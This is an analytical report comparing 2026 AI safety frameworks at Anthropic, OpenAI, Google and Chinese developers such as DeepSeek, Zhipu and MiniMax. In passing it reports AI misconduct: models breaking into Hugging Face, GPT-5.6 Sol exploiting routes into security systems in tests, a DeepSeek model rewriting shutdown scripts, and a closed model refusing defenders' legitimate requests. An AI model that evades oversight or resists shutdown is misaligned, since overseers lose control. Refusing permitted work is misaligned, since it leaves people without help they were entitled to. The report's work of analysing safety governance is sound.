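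None of the four covers hacking, although METR listed cyber operations among the risks in Anthropic's older policy. Yet concern about hacking led to Anthropic's best-known restriction. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

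Anthropic's published thresholds didn't require this restriction. The company made a separate decision about one model, much as Zhipu and Moonshot did a few months later. But Anthropic kept the weights, so it could widen or narrow access as it learned more.

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report with some passages removed, and at least 200 employees see the full text. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. If they justify going ahead largely by citing the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

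These reports must have an outside review only if they cover a model past the automated-research threshold and omit so much that readers can't judge the risk themselves. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. China has few organisations that could meet the second requirement, because safety groups there have so little independent funding.

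### OpenAI applies its strictest rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". According to the passages METR quotes, a model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

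OpenAI put the Critical rule into practice in the summer of 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned training run on hold. On 7 August it concluded that a separate model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

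OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, almost twice the score of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. OpenAI suspected Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

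OpenAI also checked whether Astra would misbehave as its earlier models had. It gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried those routes in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the harmful requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

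OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient to release Astra, 25 days after it had first suspected that the model was Critical. At first, it reserved the most advanced hacking work for a small group of testers. The rule delayed the work and forced OpenAI to add protections, but OpenAI itself judged when they were good enough. It also acknowledged that it needs a broader approach than the current framework.

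### Google's early warnings

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google runs early-warning tests designed to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before most outside releases.

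Version 3.1 added lower levels for significant but less severe harm. One of these levels covers models that understand their surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. Google assesses the risks of using such a model both inside and outside the company.

Google's framework restricts training less than OpenAI's Critical rule does. It requires safeguards against misuse before a model is released, but not before it is developed further. It does require adequate security for the weights while development continues.

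### The six arrangements side by side

| | AIIA commitments | Shanghai framework | DeepSeek's policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Data leaks, bias, "uncontrollable elements" | Cyber, biological, chemical, manipulation, loss of control | Cyber, chemical and biological, manipulation, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; automated research; misalignment |
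| How thresholds are set | Each company sets its own baselines | Intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that lead to them | Comparison with rival models, plus red lines | Descriptions of dangerous abilities | Descriptions of dangerous abilities | Descriptions of dangerous abilities |
| What happens at a threshold | "Appropriate" measures | Restrict the model at yellow, suspend work or release at red | Stricter review; at L3, weights stay private by default | Stronger protections; promised delays only under set conditions | Safeguards before release or, at Critical, during development | Safeguards, a safety case and internal approval |
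| Who decides | Each company | The developer's risk committee | The ethics committee | Chief executive and safety officer, sometimes also board and Trust | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Outside testing | No requirement | An audit for the most capable open models | Optional | Review of risk reports in certain cases | Outside testers tried to break Astra's safeguards | Outside experts where appropriate |
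| Publication | Uses and limitations, no test results | Public method; the laboratory publishes its own tests | Safety summary in each model card | Risk reports with some passages removed | Safety results in a system card | Public framework; Google may alert governments to serious risks |
| Legal force | None | None | None | Voluntary, alongside state law | Voluntary, alongside state law | Voluntary, alongside state law |
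| Open weights | "Appropriate" measures | Lower danger threshold than for closed models | Separate approval and tests without guardrails | Protection of weights against theft | Leading models stay closed | Release allowed if benefits outweigh risks |

The Shanghai column includes Concordia AI and Zhipu's companion document for open-weight models. On paper, the Shanghai framework is as strict as anything in the American columns, but no Chinese company has publicly adopted all of it.

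### Rivals, training and the law

American companies mostly set their thresholds by comparing a model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is a world with only the best AI of 2023, and for Google's misuse thresholds it is a world without generative AI. When a rival releases a stronger model, these thresholds stay the same, while DeepSeek's tiers rise.

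Google and Anthropic also compare their models with rivals', but only after examining them, while DeepSeek uses the comparison to decide how closely to examine a model. Google may accept a risk partly because another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. Anthropic can make a similar argument if its board and Trust agree, and it promises to say when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

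The second big difference in practice is that OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training for safety reasons in 2026, while no Chinese developer is known to have done so. Rules about release don't prevent accidents inside a company, and MiniMax's experience with M4 shows that Chinese developers now have that problem too.

DeepSeek's rules on open weights are more detailed than Google's. Google notes that releasing weights may let others remove the safeguards, but it allows a release whenever it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it does not explain how it makes that judgment. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly avoid this problem by keeping their best models on their own servers.

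Their control can hinder defenders. Kristy Loke writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), that defenders turned to Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 during the Hugging Face break-in after a closed American model refused their requests. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work.

American companies wrote their frameworks voluntarily, but the law now requires part of what they promise. According to METR, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match that law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic also handles the California requirements in separate documents. The document a company must legally follow can therefore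 be narrower than its better-known policy.

China has no equivalent law on catastrophic risk, so no rule requires DeepSeek to keep its policy. The European code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. DeepSeek leaves its comparisons to expert judgement, and it has no tier above L3. To meet the code's requirement for an L3 model, it would have to turn its red lines into a further, measurable tier.

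### What the Chinese cases have in common

Whenever a leading Chinese developer held back part of a model in 2026, hacking was the main concern. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Tencent all either cited the risk of hacking or removed the ability. Anthropic and OpenAI put their tightest limits on the same ability that year, so the pattern probably reflects what models everywhere had become good at. Hacking is also easier to measure than most dangers, because testers can check whether an exploit works without hurting anyone, which they could not do with a biological weapon.

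Work on misuse is also easier to advance politically in China. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that proposals about criminals misusing AI had better prospects with Chinese officials than proposals about AI escaping human control. Security officials and safety researchers can both want models to be less capable of breaking into power stations, even if they disagree about other risks.

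Most of the conditions concern the release of weights. Moonshot and Tencent changed how they trained their models, but they did so to make publishing the weights less risky. Neither company announced a level of ability at which it would stop training.

All the terms are voluntary, and state-linked bodies organised most of the collective work. The AIIA and CAICT ran the pledge, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote the main framework. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, is the important exception. The state is also involved in testing in Britain, where the AI Security Institute is a government body. But in the United States, companies and non-profits such as METR developed the first frameworks before any law required them.

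Paul Triolo, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues, describes a division of labour in China in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while institutes in Beijing define the risks and the standards. He considers the Shanghai laboratory perhaps the most technically capable Chinese institution for this work, because it trains large models itself and knows how they can fail. But he found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's unreleased model, or that its results automatically influence regulators, so a developer can ignore the laboratory.

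The companies differ most in how far they have committed themselves. DeepSeek wrote a standing rule, while Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax each announced a decision about one model, so those three could release their next models without restrictions and not break any published rule of their own. The limits also vary widely, from Zhipu's short delay to MiniMax's restriction of some abilities to institutions in China.

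Counting closed models would be a poor way to measure how seriously a Chinese company takes safety, because a company may keep weights private for other reasons. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba had closed some of its models for business reasons, not technical or political ones.

### Why the companies acted in 2026

The best-supported explanation is that the companies acted because their models were becoming more capable. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax acted after seeing their models get better at hacking, which explains both the timing and the choice of subject. The explanation fits DeepSeek less well, because the model that Concordia tested in November had weaker dangerous abilities than the best competing models, and DeepSeek wrote its policy for models it has yet to build.

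Government pressure is harder to assess. According to Graylin and colleagues, the laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. They follow the rules, which are mainly about information, but already find them burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities in July.

Later events weaken that account. ByteDance set up a department whose work includes chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and DeepSeek made loss of control one of its four main concerns. No published Chinese rule required either step. In the same collection, Triolo already saw a major change in Chinese thinking about safety since the previous year's conference. But he was looking mainly at research institutes, while Graylin was looking at companies, where change seems to have come later.

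A company can also take precautions before rules require them. DeepSeek's ethics committee fits a requirement from April, and MiniMax's decision to keep M4's most sensitive abilities in China fits the export controls the government proposed in October. Developers have reason to expect more such rules. In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, but laboratory heads told Graylin and colleagues that nobody was pressing them to stop releasing their models' weights. Graylin could not tell whether the laboratories were uninformed, the government was divided or the planned limits were narrow. In any of these cases, voluntary precautions could help a company argue that stricter rules are unnecessary.

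Foreign customers give companies another reason to show that their models are safe. Apart from video generation, Chinese AI services earn little at home, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth. A rising share of the laboratories' revenue now comes from outside China. A foreign bank, for example, will probably ask for evidence that a model is safe, and it has little use for a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

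DeepSeek's use of "systemic risk", the European Union's term for severe risks from general-purpose models, suggests that it had Europe in mind. Its four risk areas closely match those in the European code, but they match the Shanghai red lines just as well, so the list alone is weak evidence of European influence. The commercial motive may be weaker for DeepSeek than for its rivals. Graylin and colleagues describe it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, and they think its value rests on its reputation as a national champion. A scandal over a dangerous release would threaten that reputation even if DeepSeek lost no customers.

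American pressure probably matters more as a background condition than as a direct cause. Chinese participants at the conference most often asked for companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists, and Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against designations they consider unjustified. A good safety record would help their case. But Tencent limited Hy4 only in November, Alibaba has announced no comparable step, and the smaller developers moved first. The American appeals for a slowdown can't explain Zhipu's delay either, since they came a month after it.

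American influence is clearer in the documents. CAICT used American frameworks as templates, Moonshot defined acceptable risk relative to closed models, and DeepSeek uses leading controlled models, mostly American ones, to define its top tier. If American companies loosened their practices, Chinese developers would have less to measure themselves against.

Companies can have all these motives and still be sincerely concerned, and outsiders can best look for that concern in what the companies gave up. Zhipu lost little by delaying for two weeks. Moonshot accepted a measurable loss of ability and published the figure, although its model stayed competitive. DeepSeek paid for a test that it could not revise and that showed its model rewriting shutdown scripts. These sacrifices were real but small. A company would provide stronger evidence by keeping a valuable model private for a long time when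 neither regulators nor customers had asked it to. MiniMax may become the first such case if it never publishes M4's weights, though the proposed export controls could also explain that decision.

### Chip restrictions and safety testing

Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that American limits on chip exports make AI less safe. They argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese developers have more computing power, because laboratories short of chips are more likely to cut corners. Practitioners described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the best international ones. Engineers also spend time adapting models to Chinese chips, which leaves them less time to work on safety.

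Safety measures can require substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have to cut that work to about 83 per cent of its previous volume (1 ÷ 1.2). Some of the best tests for open models also need a lot of computing power. To learn what a model can do after others retrain it, the developer has to retrain it too. Moonshot could measure the effect of removing security data only by comparing two versions of its model.

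Supporters of the restrictions reply that the delays are intentional. They argue that the controls gain time, and that a laboratory that takes longer to build a model also takes longer to build a dangerous one. Graylin accepts that the controls impose a real burden but thinks tightening them further would achieve less, because Chinese companies have learned to work around them. Most still train their leading models on advanced foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad.

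A more direct objection is that each laboratory decides how to divide its chips, and might use any extra ones to train a larger model. The American developer xAI has far more computing power than Zhipu, yet the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a lower safety grade in July 2026. Many of the measures that Chinese companies lack also need almost no chips. For example, a developer can publish the results of tests it has already run, protect employees who report problems, or give a safety team the power to stop a release.

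The shortage therefore explains some missing tests much better than missing disclosure. The complaint also comes from people who want more chips for commercial reasons, though that doesn't make it false. One response would be to offer Chinese developers computing power reserved for safety tests, on machines that an outside body controls. Several people Graylin spoke to supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A body like that agency could run the machines, but developers would have to trust it with unreleased models, and the American government would have to be sure that nobody used the chips for training.
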